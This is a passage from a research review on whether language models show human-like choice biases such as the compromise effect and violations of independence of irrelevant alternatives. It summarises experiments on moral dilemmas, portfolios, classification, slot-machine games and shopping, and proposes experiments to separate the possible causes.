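*Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* tests 15 models on 307 dilemmas that start with two opposed answers. For example, a dilemma might offer a choice between reporting a colleague's mistake and keeping quiet. The researchers then add two more answers. One is a compromise, such as giving the colleague a week to report the mistake first. The other changes the terms of the problem, for example by bringing in someone whose interests the first two answers ignored.

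Graduates wrote the added answers for 164 of the dilemmas, and GPT-5 wrote them for the other 143. Five people judged each dilemma, and the researchers used the majority answer. They gave each model every dilemma in five different prompts, with the answers shuffled, and again used the majority answer. The table shows how often that answer was the compromise.

| Who chose | Compromise written by people | Compromise written by GPT-5 |
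|---|---|---|
| People | 34.8% | 37.8% |
| GPT-5 | 32.3% | 69.9% |
| Other models with unpublished weights | 29.3% | 55.0% |
| Models with published weights | 20.4% | 45.2% |
| All 15 models | 25.9% | 52.1% |

Over all 307 dilemmas, people chose the compromise about 36% of the time and models about 38%, but only the models' choices depended much on whether a human or GPT-5 wrote it. Models chose the human-written compromises about as often as they would by chance (25%, with four answers to choose from) and GPT-5's compromises twice as often. People chose the two kinds at nearly the same rate.

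The models may therefore have responded more to GPT-5's writing style, or to how well it balances the two sides, than to the idea of a compromise. The comparison is not conclusive because GPT-5 and the human writers worked on different dilemmas. But if GPT-5's dilemmas had been easier to settle by compromise, people should also have chosen its compromises more often.

None of these shares measures the compromise effect, because the compromise is the added option and has no earlier share to compare with. To test for the effect, the researchers would have to offer the compromise from the start. A model would first choose between reporting the mistake and giving the colleague a week. The researchers would then add keeping quiet as a third option, which would make the week's delay the middle one. If the delay's share rose, that would be a compromise effect. The compromise would be worded the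 same way in both choices, so its quality could not explain the rise.

The prompts could also have favoured a compromise because they emphasised ethics, feasibility and resolving the conflict. When the researchers varied the wording, the share of compromise choices changed. The models rarely chose a compromise when a dilemma concerned safety, so any general tendency to compromise has limits.

### Adding a portfolio that nobody should want

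Buchanan and Foster tested IIA, the rule that an added option should not change the odds between two others, in 12 models from six companies. The models chose between investment portfolios described by their expected return and their risk, measured as the standard deviation of the return. The researchers then added a third portfolio, corresponding to the nurse at (2, 2), with a lower return and a higher risk than both originals.

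They score each model from the change in the log odds between the two original portfolios, D:

I = 2 / (1 + exp(|D|))

The index I is 1 if the odds do not change and approaches 0 as the change grows. If the two original options start with equal shares, the one that gains ends up with 1 − I/2 of the choices that go to either of them. The table applies this formula to six of the models.

| Model | IIA index | What a 50–50 split would become |
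|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.920 | 54–46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.802 | 60–40 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.586 | 71–29 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.503 | 75–25 |
| GPT-4o | 0.301 | 85–15 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.122 | 94–6 |

These are the study's highest and lowest scores and four from in between. The shifts are large for an option with nothing to recommend it, but sampling error may exaggerate some of them. Buchanan and Foster had to estimate shares from repeated answers for most of the closed models, and random errors in either direction lower the index because it ignores the sign of D.

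The models did not simply misunderstand the portfolios. When one portfolio was better on both return and risk, every model gave it the higher probability. When the models compared three portfolios two at a time, their rankings were also nearly always consistent.

Buchanan and Foster say that, of the six requirements they tested, models did worst on independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). By their scores, however, 11 of the 12 models did even worse at giving two identical portfolios equal shares. They discount that failure because an investor gets the same thing either way.

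They also suggest that the two failures are related, and that a model with a strong bias towards one label will be more easily affected by a longer list. The published scores support this only weakly, since the correlation between the two scores is about 0.24 across all 12 models. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, for example, had the lowest possible score for treating identical portfolios alike but one of the highest for IIA.

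Adding an option usually changed how strongly a model preferred one portfolio over another, but much less often changed which one it preferred. A change in odds is therefore most likely to reverse a preference when two options are nearly tied. Experiments on the compromise effect usually start from such a tie, so they are especially sensitive to any effect of a longer list, even one unrelated to which option is in the middle.

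The test cannot show whether a model favours middle options, because the added portfolio put neither original in the middle. The added portfolio was also worse than both originals, so it could not produce an attraction effect. The index does not measure direction, so a shift towards the safer portfolio would get the same score as an equal shift towards the riskier one.

### Adding a category

Rajput and colleagues do report the direction of the change in choices. They mainly tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option on a list instead of writing text. In 299,463 calls, they asked it to sort customer requests and news items into categories. They wrote down their hypotheses and decision rules before collecting the data.

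For each message, Jev first chose between the right category and its strongest wrong rival, then chose again with a third category added. The next table shows the results for the customer requests, with shifts in log odds. The typical shift measures size regardless of direction and excludes random variation between identical calls. The average shift is positive when the odds move towards the right answer, and it comes from lists with the new category last.

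| Added category | Typical shift | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| From an unrelated subject | 0.20–0.23 | +0.05 |
| Random, from the same subject | 0.20–0.21 | +0.03 |
| Similar to the right answer | 0.26–0.31 | +0.01 |
| Similar to the wrong answer | 0.24–0.32 | +0.10 |
| Paraphrase of the wrong answer | 0.43–0.52 | +0.36 |

A shift of 0.20 turns an even split into 55–45, and a shift of 0.52 turns it into 63–37. Even a category from an unrelated subject, which got at most 0.1% of the probability, changed the odds between the other two. These figures cover only messages for which both original categories had a realistic chance. Across all the banking messages, adding a category that wasn't a paraphrase changed Jev's top choice only 5% or 6% of the time.

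The average shifts suggest a similarity effect. A category that resembled the wrong answer took probability from it, which helped the right answer. Rajput and colleagues had reasoned that an attraction effect would make the wrong answer more popular, and they reject that prediction.

The test shows only that resemblance alone did not help the wrong answer. The attraction effect also requires the target to be better than the decoy, and a category such as "lost card" has no attributes on which it could be better or worse than "stolen card". Jev might still favour the nurse at (3, 6) when a worse candidate at (2, 5) also applies.

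The paraphrases resemble the two Beethoven recordings in Debreu's example. On average, Jev gave the right answer a probability of 65.6% before the researchers added a paraphrase of the wrong answer and 64.0% after. Luce's rule, which treats the paraphrase as a separate option as likely as the original wrong answer, would have cut this to about 49%. Rewording a wrong answer should not change the right answer's probability, and Jev came much closer to that result by violating IIA than it would have by obeying it. However, it did not treat the two wordings as fully equivalent, since the paraphrase got only a third of their combined probability.

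The shifts grew with the length of the list. With 255 options, the typical shift was 1.02 when the extra categories came from unrelated subjects and 0.80 when the researchers used categories from the same subject first. The unrelated categories also shifted the odds away from the right answer by an average of 0.31.

*Rigel-Ladon* (Khan, Tiwari and Kumar, 2026) repeated the IIA test on Laya, a small model with published weights that also gives each option a probability. The test used lists of 2 to 35 options, with each longer list containing all the options of the shorter ones. Each doubling of the list raised the log odds of the right answer against a fixed rival by 0.24 to 2.07, depending on the questions and the version of the model. In Jev, by contrast, unrelated categories had lowered the right answer's odds against a rival.

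Laya still made more mistakes on longer lists, because there were more wrong answers to choose from. If IIA held and every wrong option were equally strong, the odds of a correct answer would be inversely proportional to the number of wrong options. A model that is right 95% of the time with one wrong option would be right 63% of the time with 11. Khan and colleagues found that the odds fell more slowly, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of wrong options raised to a power between 0.68 and 0.88. At a power of 0.8, the same model would be right 74% of the time with 11 wrong options.

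They also tried to predict Laya's choices from long lists by combining its answers about pairs of options. The predicted accuracy was within 4.7 points of the actual accuracy, but the predicted probabilities were off by 9 to 23 points. As with the portfolios, the added options affected the strength of a preference more than the choice itself.

Khan and colleagues did not control how similar the added options were to the existing ones, so their results cannot separate a similarity effect from the effect of a longer list. They also used text that another language model had written and labelled, which may make the questions easier or more uniform than real ones.

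### Scoring each option separately

Rajput and colleagues also tried to remove the influence of the other options by asking Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each category instead of giving it a list. Adding a category then changed the log ratio between two others by no more than 0.02. This worked even when they sent all the questions in one call, because Jev's answer to one question hardly depended on the others.

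But taking the category with the highest "yes" probability as the answer was 8.7 percentage points less accurate than having Jev choose from the list. With 128 categories, accuracy was 69% with the separate questions and 85% with the list.

One possible reason is that the categories help define one another. A bank customer's message asking where their money is could fit "refund", but listing "refund not received" as well makes it clear that the second category fits better. Asking about each category separately removes this information along with any bias the list creates.

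A recruiter could use the same method by asking a model to score each candidate in a separate prompt. The compromise effect could not then occur in the scores, because (3, 6) is a middle option only relative to the other candidates. Accuracy might fall less than it did in sorting messages, since six years of patient care mean the same no matter who else applies. Rajput and colleagues did not test this, and their result comes from a task with right answers, while there is no right answer when choosing between two equally good nurses.

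### What a breach of IIA implies

A compromise effect on either measure violates IIA, so a model that kept the odds between two options fixed could not have one. The violations in these experiments make a compromise effect possible, but the odds can change for many other reasons.

The notation of Zhang and colleagues makes the gap precise. They split an option's value into a part of its own, a part for the influence of each other option, and a part for the joint influence of each group of other options. Write v_t(d) for the decoy's influence on the target, and v_t(c, d) for the joint influence of the competitor and the decoy on the target. If the values go into the softmax formula at a temperature of 1, adding the decoy changes the log odds of target against competitor by

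[v_t(d) − v_c(d)] + [v_t(c, d) − v_c(t, d)]

An IIA test measures only this total, and a similarity, attraction or compromise effect could each make it positive. The total also depends on which decoy the experimenter adds, and a model's reaction to (2, 2) is weak evidence of how it would react to (1, 8). Buchanan and Foster's scores therefore cannot rank models by the strength of their compromise effect. Llama 3.1 8B could have a strong compromise effect despite its high IIA score, and Gemma 4 could have none.

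A breach can even reduce support for the middle option. With the hiring panel whose members each looked at only one skill, candidate (3, 6) lost all support once candidate (1, 8) applied. Basu Mallik and colleagues explain that a compromise option is never the best on any attribute, so a rule that considers only the best option on each attribute will not choose it.

A similarity effect like Jev's might also hurt a middle candidate such as (3, 6), since the added option (1, 8) is more similar to it than to (6, 3). To find a compromise effect in such a model, an experimenter would need to take Simonson's precautions and use a decoy that is either distant or unavailable.

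It is still unknown how adding an extreme option changes Jev's choices. Rajput and colleagues leave tests of the compromise effect to future work, along with a test of regularity and a comparison with people. Such tests need not be expensive, since their four main experiments cost $6.79 in total.

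## What could produce the effect in a language model

Some explanations of the effect in people cannot apply directly to a language model, because it doesn't have to justify its choice to a manager or live with the camera it picks. At least four other causes could make it favour a middle option. It could copy people's choices, or what people write about them. Preference tuning, the later training on instructions and human judgements, could teach it to choose cautiously. It could compare the options with one another as it reads them, or it could guess from the options what the user wants.

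These causes can work together. The closest evidence for each comes from studies of other biases, and none of those studies tested the compromise effect.

### Copying people

A language model first learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, a stage called *pretraining*. That text probably includes reviews by people who bought the mid-priced camera, advice to shops about adding an expensive product, and summaries of Simonson's experiments. A model that predicts such text well might pick middle options because people do.

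Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tested how readily models copy human preferences that have no basis in value. They told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B that two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, had equal value, but that people preferred one of them, for example by choosing 11 Tenits over 12 Tanas. They swapped the names in half of the runs.

The models then chose between a lottery and a sure amount. The lottery paid 10 coins in a randomly chosen currency, and the sure amount was 10, 8 or 5 coins. A run followed the crowd if the model took the sure amount when it was in the popular currency but not when it was in the other one. When the sure amount was 10 coins, both choices were worth the same, and 37.5% of the runs followed the crowd. When it was 5 coins, following the crowd meant giving up half the money, and 17% still did so.

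In a second experiment, the prompt said that people chose 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas. Anyone would do this if the coins were worth the same, so the choices were not evidence that people liked Tenits more. The models still favoured Tenits about as strongly as before, and every GPT-4o run treated the reported choices as a sign that people preferred Tenits. A human reader might well have drawn the same conclusion, because the prompt also said that people "tend to treat them differently".

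Yechiam and Tarabeih also tested loss aversion, which Simonson and Tversky think underlies the compromise effect. They told the models how people in a fictitious experiment had responded to coin-toss bets, then offered the models the same bets. Both models gave losses more weight when the people described were loss-averse than when they sought gains. The stated number of participants, 10,583 or 43, made almost no difference.

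In another test, the models read the abstract of a real scientific paper before choosing. Without an abstract, GPT-4o weighted losses about 1.09 times as heavily as gains. The ratio rose to 1.79 after an abstract that reported a human average of 1.96, and was 1.04 after one that reported 1.07. The prompt told the models to use only the information provided, so GPT-4o may have matched the abstracts partly because it was following that instruction.

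A change of this size could considerably alter the compromise effect. If the same weights applied to comparisons between nurses, the loss-weighting rule would give (3, 6) a lead over (6, 3) of 0.27 points at a weight of 1.09 and 2.4 points at 1.79. Under the softmax formula with a temperature of 1, its relative share would be 57% at the lower weight and 91% at the higher one. But nobody has shown that a model's weighting of losses in bets carries over to comparisons between candidates.

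All these experiments included the human choices in the prompt. They show that models copy what is in the prompt, which is weaker evidence about what the models learned in pretraining.

Copying people accurately would also not explain the hiring result. In people, the middle option's gain is clear on the relative measure but weak on the absolute one, yet GPT-4 chose the middle option more often in absolute terms. A model might show a larger effect than people do if it copies the general finding that people choose the middle option, but not the size of the effect or its exceptions. The insensitivity to sample size makes this plausible.

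If copying is the cause, newer models should show a stronger effect to the extent that they were trained on more writing about it. The increase should be largest for familiar products. For those products, the models should also reproduce polarization, with the cheapest option losing the most.

### Preference tuning

The people who judge a model's answers have different tastes, and the model has no information about who will judge the next one. A middle option is the safest choice when the judge is unknown, so tuning might reward choosing middle options.

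*Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* reports that models with unpublished weights generally preferred compromises to answers that reframed the dilemma, regardless of size or age. But a fixed preference for moderation cannot explain a choice between (3, 6) and (6, 3). To produce the compromise effect, tuning would have to teach the model to favour an option because of its position among the others. This is possible because the judges see all the options in the prompt.

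In 2023, *Instructed to Bias* made the first comparison of tuned and untuned models on a related effect, the attraction effect. The models chose between phones, cars, frying pans or properties described by price and quality. The decoy was worse than the target on price, quality or both. The table shows how many percentage points the decoy added to the target's share, both when the target was the more expensive of the original two options and when it was the cheaper.

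| Model | Tuning | Expensive target | Cheaper target |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 DaVinci | none | −15 | −17 |
| DaVinci-002 | instructions | −13 | −8 |
| DaVinci-003 | instructions and human feedback | −2 | +8 |
| T5 | none | +2 | −15 |
| Flan-T5 | instructions | −18 | +20 |
| Mistral 7B | none | +3 | −5 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | instructions | +24 | −3 |

The study concludes that tuning introduces or amplifies biases. The evidence for the attraction effect is mixed, since three of the six scores are positive and three are negative in the most heavily tuned version of each family. The other two biases studied, a preference for guaranteed outcomes and a tendency to judge arguments by whether their conclusions are believable, rose more consistently.

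Some of the increase may also come from tuned models learning to ignore the decoy. The untuned DaVinci almost always chose the last option in the list. Because the researchers used every possible order, a model that always does this will pick the target half the time from a pair and a third of the time from a trio, which gives a score of −17. Random guessing gives the same score. Ignoring the decoy is enough to raise the score to 0, so only a score above 0 shows an attraction effect.

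Flan-T5's score of −18 has a different cause. The model chose the expensive target nearly every time before the decoy appeared, so the target's share could fall a long way but barely rise.

When the test began with an unrelated sample question, GPT-4 scored +38 for the expensive target and +5 for the cheaper one, while DaVinci-003 scored 0 and +3. The researchers had no untuned GPT-4 for comparison, so they could not tell whether tuning was responsible. Tuning's role is also unclear in the hiring experiment. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were both tuned, so tuning can explain the difference between them only if its amount or kind differed.

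### Swapping the tuning data

A tuned model may show a bias because tuning created it or because tuning brought out something left by pretraining. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tried to separate these causes by tuning OLMo-7B and T5-11B each on its own usual instructions and on the other's, using three random seeds for every combination. They measured 32 biases, which did not include the attraction or compromise effect.

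Models that shared pretraining had more similar bias scores than models that shared tuning data. On a scale from −1 to 1 for how well the models fit into groups, grouping by pretraining scored 0.10 and grouping by tuning data scored 0.03. Both figures are low, so neither factor separates the models clearly. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had tuned.

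Loss aversion seems to be an exception. The table gives its average score over the three seeds, where a positive score means a bias in the human direction.

| Pretrained model | Tuned on Tulu-2 | Tuned on Flan |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 0.19 | −0.09 |
| T5-11B | 0.17 | −0.02 |

For loss aversion, the tuning data matter more than the pretrained model. Tulu-2 consists of conversations with an assistant, while Flan is a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks. Loss aversion is one of 32 biases, and T5's three scores after tuning on Tulu-2 ranged from 0.02 to 0.30, so the pattern could be chance. Still, the overall result does not show that pretraining is the main source of every bias, and loss aversion is one of the biases more relevant to the compromise effect.

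The swap also involved only instructions, so it did not test training on human judgements, which seems the most likely source of a habit of playing safe. If such training causes the compromise effect, the effect should be stronger in newer models that developers tune harder to please human judges, and weaker in those whose training rewards correct answers instead.

### What reward models assume

To tune a language model on human judgements, developers often train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict which answers people will choose. They then adjust the language model so that its answers get high rewards. The usual reward model follows Luce's rule, taking the exponential of each answer's reward as its strength. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) argue in *RLHF and IIA* that this assumption can lead to high rewards for the wrong answers.

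Suppose 60% of people like detailed answers and 40% like short ones, and nobody cares which detailed answer they get. If they are offered one of each, 60% choose the detailed answer, and the reward model correctly gives it the higher reward. But if they are offered two detailed answers and one short one, each detailed answer gets 30% of the choices and the short one gets 40%. Under Luce's rule, the reward model must then give the short answer the higher reward, although most people like it less.

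Xu and colleagues produced this failure with real text. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whether Oppenheimer had won a Nobel Prize, and used GPT-4 in place of human judges. The GPT-4 judge chose one of GPT-4's more informative answers about 70% of the time. A reward model trained on pairs picked the preferred answer in about 70% of new cases. When each training question instead had one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4, accuracy fell below 50%.

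This argument does not extend easily to the compromise effect. Standard reward models fail in this way only when there are more than two answers per question, but developers commonly collect judgements on pairs. Some other tuning methods can fail even with pairs, when one kind of answer can be worded in many more ways than another.

More importantly, the argument concerns alternative answers to the same prompt. In the hiring experiment, the alternatives are candidates inside the prompt, so adding (1, 8) creates a new prompt. A reward model can follow Luce's rule within each prompt and still give "hire (3, 6)" a higher reward in the second prompt than in the first, so the assumption neither causes nor prevents a compromise effect.

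Even where the failure occurs, it seems more likely to hurt moderate answers. If a question has several similar moderate answers and one extreme one, supporters of the moderate answers divide their support among them, so each earns less reward than it should.

### Comparing options inside the prompt

Because a model's answer depends on the whole prompt, some form of comparison between the candidates could arise without any human example to copy.

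The classification tests give some support to this. Among the small models, Qwen3.5-4B-Base had the largest change in odds when Rajput and colleagues added a category. It had only been pretrained, so strong sensitivity to the other options does not require preference tuning. But on the harder messages it chose the right category from a pair only 55% of the time, so its sensitivity may partly reflect its weakness at the task.

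Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024) tested comparison more directly in *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models*. They gave models a game with eight slot machines in four fixed pairs, with average payouts of $15 and $18, $21 and $24, $27 and $30, and $33 and $36. After 20 rounds within these pairs, the models chose between new combinations of machines, with every earlier payout still listed in the prompt.

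The revealing choices were between machines such as the $18 one, the better of its pair, and the $21 one, the worse of its pair. A model that compares average payouts should choose the $21 machine, but one that has encoded only how each machine did against its partner may choose the $18 one. The table shows how often each model chose the machine that paid $3 more, across three such combinations with 30 runs each.

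| Prompt | GPT-4 Turbo | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 13–17% | 47–53% |
| Rate your feelings about each machine first | 20–30% | 57–63% |
| Estimate the expected winnings from each machine first | 80–100% | 80–93% |
| Payout differences within pairs spelled out | 3% | 10–17% |
| Each payout on its own line | 80–87% | 43–53% |

With the standard prompt, GPT-4 Turbo usually chose the worse machine, while Llama 2 was close to chance. Asking for expected winnings removed the bias in both models. Asking them to rate their feelings had little effect, so they had to work out the relevant quantity before choosing, not just write something down. Spelling out the differences made the bias much stronger, and Llama 2 then chose the $18 machine over the $33 one in 24 of 30 runs.

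*Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2025) extended the work to five games and four models. The models as a group showed a significant bias in two games when the payouts were simply listed, and in four when the comparisons were spelled out. Spelling out the comparisons raised accuracy within the original pairs from 75% to 82% but lowered it in new combinations from 77% to 73%. The researchers also found preliminary signs of relative values in the internal activity of a model that had only been pretrained.

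Unlike the options in a compromise test, each machine in these games has only one attribute, its payout, so there is no trade-off and no middle option. The bias towards a machine comes from the machine it was paired with earlier, which is no longer on offer, whereas a compromise decoy is still in the list. The results show that models can value options by comparison, but comparison alone does not favour the middle. As the models of human choice showed, a large disadvantage must also count for more than an equally large advantage, and the slot machine games do not test this.

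If models show the effect because they compare options with each other, it should appear in both untuned and tuned models, and newer models should stop showing it when they work out each option's value before answering. Tests with slot machines may overstate how well this calculation works, because one machine pays more than the others. In a choice between two equally good nurses, the calculation produces a tie, and the model must choose on some other basis.

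### Guessing what the user wants

When a user asks a chatbot to choose between laptops at $600, $1,000 and $2,500, the list suggests that they would consider both a cheap machine and an expensive one, so the middle one may be a sensible guess. This resembles the hiking boots example, except that the information comes from the user instead of the shop. Developers train models to work out what users mean, so a model could learn to make such guesses.

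In Yechiam and Tarabeih's prompts about invented currencies, GPT-4o inferred a preference from choices that revealed none, perhaps because it assumed that the prompt mentioned those choices for a reason. A model that assumes this might also assume that an irrelevant candidate was listed for a reason. This is only indirect evidence, because the prompts described what people had chosen, while a list of options only shows what is available.

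This explanation fits shopping better than hiring, because a recruiter does not normally decide who applies. A model could still treat (1, 8) as a hint that patient care matters more than Valkanova and Yordanov said in their prompt. But changing the weight it gives each attribute cannot by itself raise the share of choices going to (3, 6) above an even split.

If models do make such guesses, better models should make them more selectively. A newer model should favour the middle laptop when the user has picked the three options, and favour it less when the prompt says that a computer picked them at random.

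### An experiment to separate the causes

A first test could remove as many of these causes as possible. Suppose a model has to choose between crystals that differ in two invented attributes, "velk" and "orrin". The prompt says that more of each is better, that both count equally, and that a computer drew the crystals at random. The crystals have the same values as the nurses, with (1, 8) and (8, 1) as mirrored decoys. The model is untuned and has published weights, so that researchers can read its choice shares directly.

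The experimenter would first check that the model chooses (4, 4) over (3, 3) in either order. A model that fails is probably choosing by position, so its lack of a compromise effect would be uninformative. For models that pass, the size of the effect is the relative share of (3, 6) with the decoy at (1, 8), minus its relative share with the decoy at (8, 1). The experimenter would then change one thing at a time.

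| Change to the test | Cause that predicts a larger effect |
|---|---|
| Replace velk and orrin with price and quality | Copying people |
| Use the tuned version of the same model | Preference tuning |
| Spell out every difference between the crystals | Comparison inside the prompt |
| Say that the user picked the crystals | Guessing what the user wants |

Both versions of the model should get the same plain-text prompt, because using a chat format for the tuned version would change the prompt format as well as the tuning. Testing both kinds of attributes, with and without each of the two wording changes, gives eight conditions. Each condition needs 28 prompts to cover the orders and the mirrored decoys, so each model needs 224 prompts.

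An effect in the starting case would suggest that the model is comparing the options, since the prompt contains no familiar product and no user's choice to interpret. Copying could still play a part, because the model may have learned from ordinary writing that the middle option is usually a good choice and could apply this to crystals it has never read about. Researchers would have to test this by training small models on text with and without such advice.

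Testing one tuned model would not be enough to establish the role of tuning either. T5's loss aversion scores varied widely between random seeds even when the data was the same, so the experimenter should tune the same base model several times, and on more than one dataset.

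## Whether newer models show the effect more strongly

Valkanova and Yordanov found clearer signs of the compromise effect in GPT-4 than in GPT-3.5. The idea that newer models favour the middle option more strongly comes from this comparison of two models. The researchers did not claim that the effect would keep growing in later models, and their experiment gives little reason to expect it.

With one model per generation, the difference could come from anything that distinguishes the two, including size, training data and preference tuning. It could also be chance. T5's loss aversion scores varied widely between random seeds, and GPT-4's tendency to favour a middle option might also vary with the seed.

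Valkanova and Yordanov also measured the two models in different ways. A bigger problem is that GPT-4 was much more decisive than GPT-3.5 in any given listing order, even between (3, 6) and (6, 3), which should have been chosen about equally often. This difference alone can change the measured size of a compromise effect.

### The same pull in a more decisive model

Suppose a model treats the target as better than the competitor by the equivalent of d years of experience. Its probability of choosing the target over the competitor is

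P = 1 / (1 + exp(−b d))

Here b measures how decisive the model is. Lowering the temperature raises b, but a model can also be decisive at a temperature of 1 if its logits are far apart.

In the original pair, d is 0 and P is 50% for any b. Suppose adding (1, 8) makes the target look better by 0.4 years. The target's relative share rises to 60% if b is 1 and to 88% if b is 5. The pull towards the middle is the same in both models, but the effect looks nearly four times as large in the more decisive model, where b is 5.

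The contrast is even sharper on the absolute measure, which Valkanova and Yordanov used. In the last row of the table, the decoy is assumed to look exactly as good as the competitor.

| Situation | b = 1 | b = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No decoy, but the target has one more year of experience | 73% | 99% |
| Decoy added, target's relative share | 60% | 88% |
| Decoy added, target's own share | 43% | 79% |

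The target's own share falls by 7 points in one model and rises by 29 in the other. It rises whenever b is above about 1.7. One model could therefore show "strong indications" of the effect while another with the same pull towards the middle shows weak ones or none.

The formula contains only the product of b and d, so the shares from the hiring sets aren't enough to separate the two. As the first row of the table suggests, an experimenter could separate them by giving the target one more year of experience and measuring how far the log odds move. In both columns, the decoy moves the log odds 0.4 times as far as the extra year does, so the models would have the same pull if it were measured in years of experience. Valkanova and Yordanov gave the target and competitor the same experience throughout, so their results don't allow this comparison.

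### Uneven starts and listing orders

A starting share far from one half can hide an effect. The next table applies the same two shifts in log odds, 0.4 and 2, to different starting shares.

| Starting share | After a shift of 0.4 | After a shift of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 7% |
| 10% | 14% | 45% |
| 50% | 60% | 88% |
| 90% | 93% | 99% |
| 99% | 99.3% | 99.9% |

A decisive model will rarely start near 50% in any one listing order, because even a small preference for a position can settle the choice. Suppose that being listed before the rival is worth one year of experience. The target's relative share still starts at 50% when averaged over both orders of the target and competitor. A pull of 0.4 years toward the target then raises that average to 58% if b is 1, but only to 52% if b is 5. The more decisive model seems to have the weaker effect, even though the pull is the same.

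When b is very high, the model switches its choice completely in a given listing order if the pull towards the target is stronger than the advantage of the competitor's position. Otherwise its choice barely changes. GPT-4 switched like this in one order for the nursing job with an attraction decoy. Switching could also explain why GPT-4's bias varied more than GPT-3.5's in all of Valkanova and Yordanov's experiments. Sampling error would add only about three points of variation per comparison.

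Decisiveness could therefore have exaggerated the difference between the two models or hidden part of it. The published maps of bias do not show which.

Rajput and colleagues avoid some of these problems in their test of IIA. They measure changes in log odds, which treat a given proportional change in the odds the same at any starting share. They limit this analysis to messages where both original categories had a probability of at least 5%, and add 0.005 to each probability to keep the log odds finite when a probability is zero.

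They also correct for random variation, which makes shifts look larger when a study ignores their direction. They run each set of options twice and calculate

y = ΔL² − (n₂² + n₃²) / 2

Here ΔL is the change in log odds from adding a third option, n₂ is the difference between identical runs with two options, and n₃ is the same difference with three options. The average of y over many messages estimates the square of the real shift. Without this correction, a model whose shares come from sampling would look more sensitive than one whose probabilities researchers can read exactly.

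A change in log odds still grows with b, so comparing models also requires something like the extra-year test. Adding an option may also change b. In Rajput and colleagues' data, adding unrelated categories moved the odds towards the right answer only when the model already favoured it, which suggests that the longer list made the model slightly more decisive. If a target starts at 60% and b rises by half, its relative share becomes 65% even without a compromise effect. Mirrored decoys help detect this, because a rise in b would increase the same candidate's share equally whether the decoy was (8, 1) or (1, 8).

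### Human-like preferences and accurate beliefs

A broader comparison of older and newer models gives some indirect support to the idea that newer models show the effect more strongly. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 16 questions from psychology, none of which concerns the compromise effect. They tested a large recent model, a smaller recent one and an older one from each of the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families. The GPT models were GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, respectively.

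Six questions tested preferences, such as whether a model gives losses extra weight or avoids bets with unknown odds. Ten tested beliefs, such as whether a run of heads makes tails more likely. Each model answered each question about 100 times. The researchers classed each answer as rational, human-like (matching the usual human mistake), or neither. The table shows differences in percentage points.

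| Comparison | Preferences: human-like | Preferences: rational | Beliefs: human-like | Beliefs: rational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large recent models minus older ones | +27 | −23 | −33 | +41 |
| Large recent models minus smaller ones | +22 | −33 | −16 | +24 |

All of these differences are significant except the 22-point one. As models advanced, their preferences became more like people's, and their beliefs became more accurate.

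A choice between two equally good nurses is more like a preference question, because it has no right answer. If the same pattern holds, newer models should show a stronger compromise effect. But some of the effect in shoppers seems to come from what they infer from the products on sale. A model with more accurate beliefs might rely less on such inferences when the set of options carries no information, as in hiring.

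Each model also answered only six preference questions, and its answers to a given question usually all fell into the same class. Among the four large recent models, this was true of 18 of the 24 model-question pairs. A small change in a model's inclination could therefore move a question from 0% to 100% human-like, which would raise that model's average by 17 points.

Models of the same generation differed widely on the question about loss aversion. GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B gave the rational answer every time, while Claude 3 Opus gave the human-like answer 66% of the time and Gemini 1.5 Pro did so 88% of the time. Simonson and Tversky trace the compromise effect to loss aversion, but GPT-4 showed no loss aversion on this question. Either its preference for middle candidates has another cause, or a model can treat losses in a bet differently from disadvantages in a comparison.

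The comparison by size also has a weakness, because Bini and colleagues treat GPT-4o as the smaller version of GPT-4, although OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's size and it scored slightly higher than GPT-4 on a general test of knowledge. They found a similar pattern in a separate task, in which models looked at charts of share prices and decided how much to invest. The larger models' investments depended more on visually striking price movements, as people's do, though for the GPT models the difference was not significant on one of the two measures.

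Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback makes preferences more human-like, while more data and computing power make beliefs more accurate, but they did not test either idea. Their results also show that prompt wording can matter as much as a model's generation. They first told the models to act as rational investors, then added a summary of human biases and an instruction to avoid them. On three questions about risk, the addition cut the share of rational answers by 29 percentage points.

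### Opposite trends with size

*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026), a more recent shopping experiment, found no consistent trend with model size. It tested 12 models using a set of about 140,000 choices between a standard product and a better, more expensive one, though not every model was tested on every choice.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 generated 100 products in five versions each, from budget to luxury, and GPT 5.4 scored the quality of each description. Each question paired two neighbouring versions, such as a $29.99 fishing reel and a $69.99 one. Each pair appeared in both orders, which gave 800 questions.

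Each question came in 11 forms. One said only that the shopper needed the product. The other ten each added a cue from one of five pairs. In each pair, one cue encouraged the shopper to think about enjoyment and the other about practicality. For example, a shopper looking for a chef's knife might have just earned a treat or be making an ordinary purchase. The researchers also varied the price or quality of the better product to see how much each attribute mattered.

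Every model chose the better product more often with the enjoyment cues, and the average model was more than twice as likely to choose it. The treat cue had the largest effect.

The trend with size differed between model families. The four Qwen 3 models range from 4 to 32 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. The two larger ones responded less to the cues than the two smaller ones. In the Gemma 3 family, the effect was about three times as large at 27 billion parameters as at 4 billion. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the commercial frontier models tested, responded more to the cues on average than the largest Qwen 3 model.

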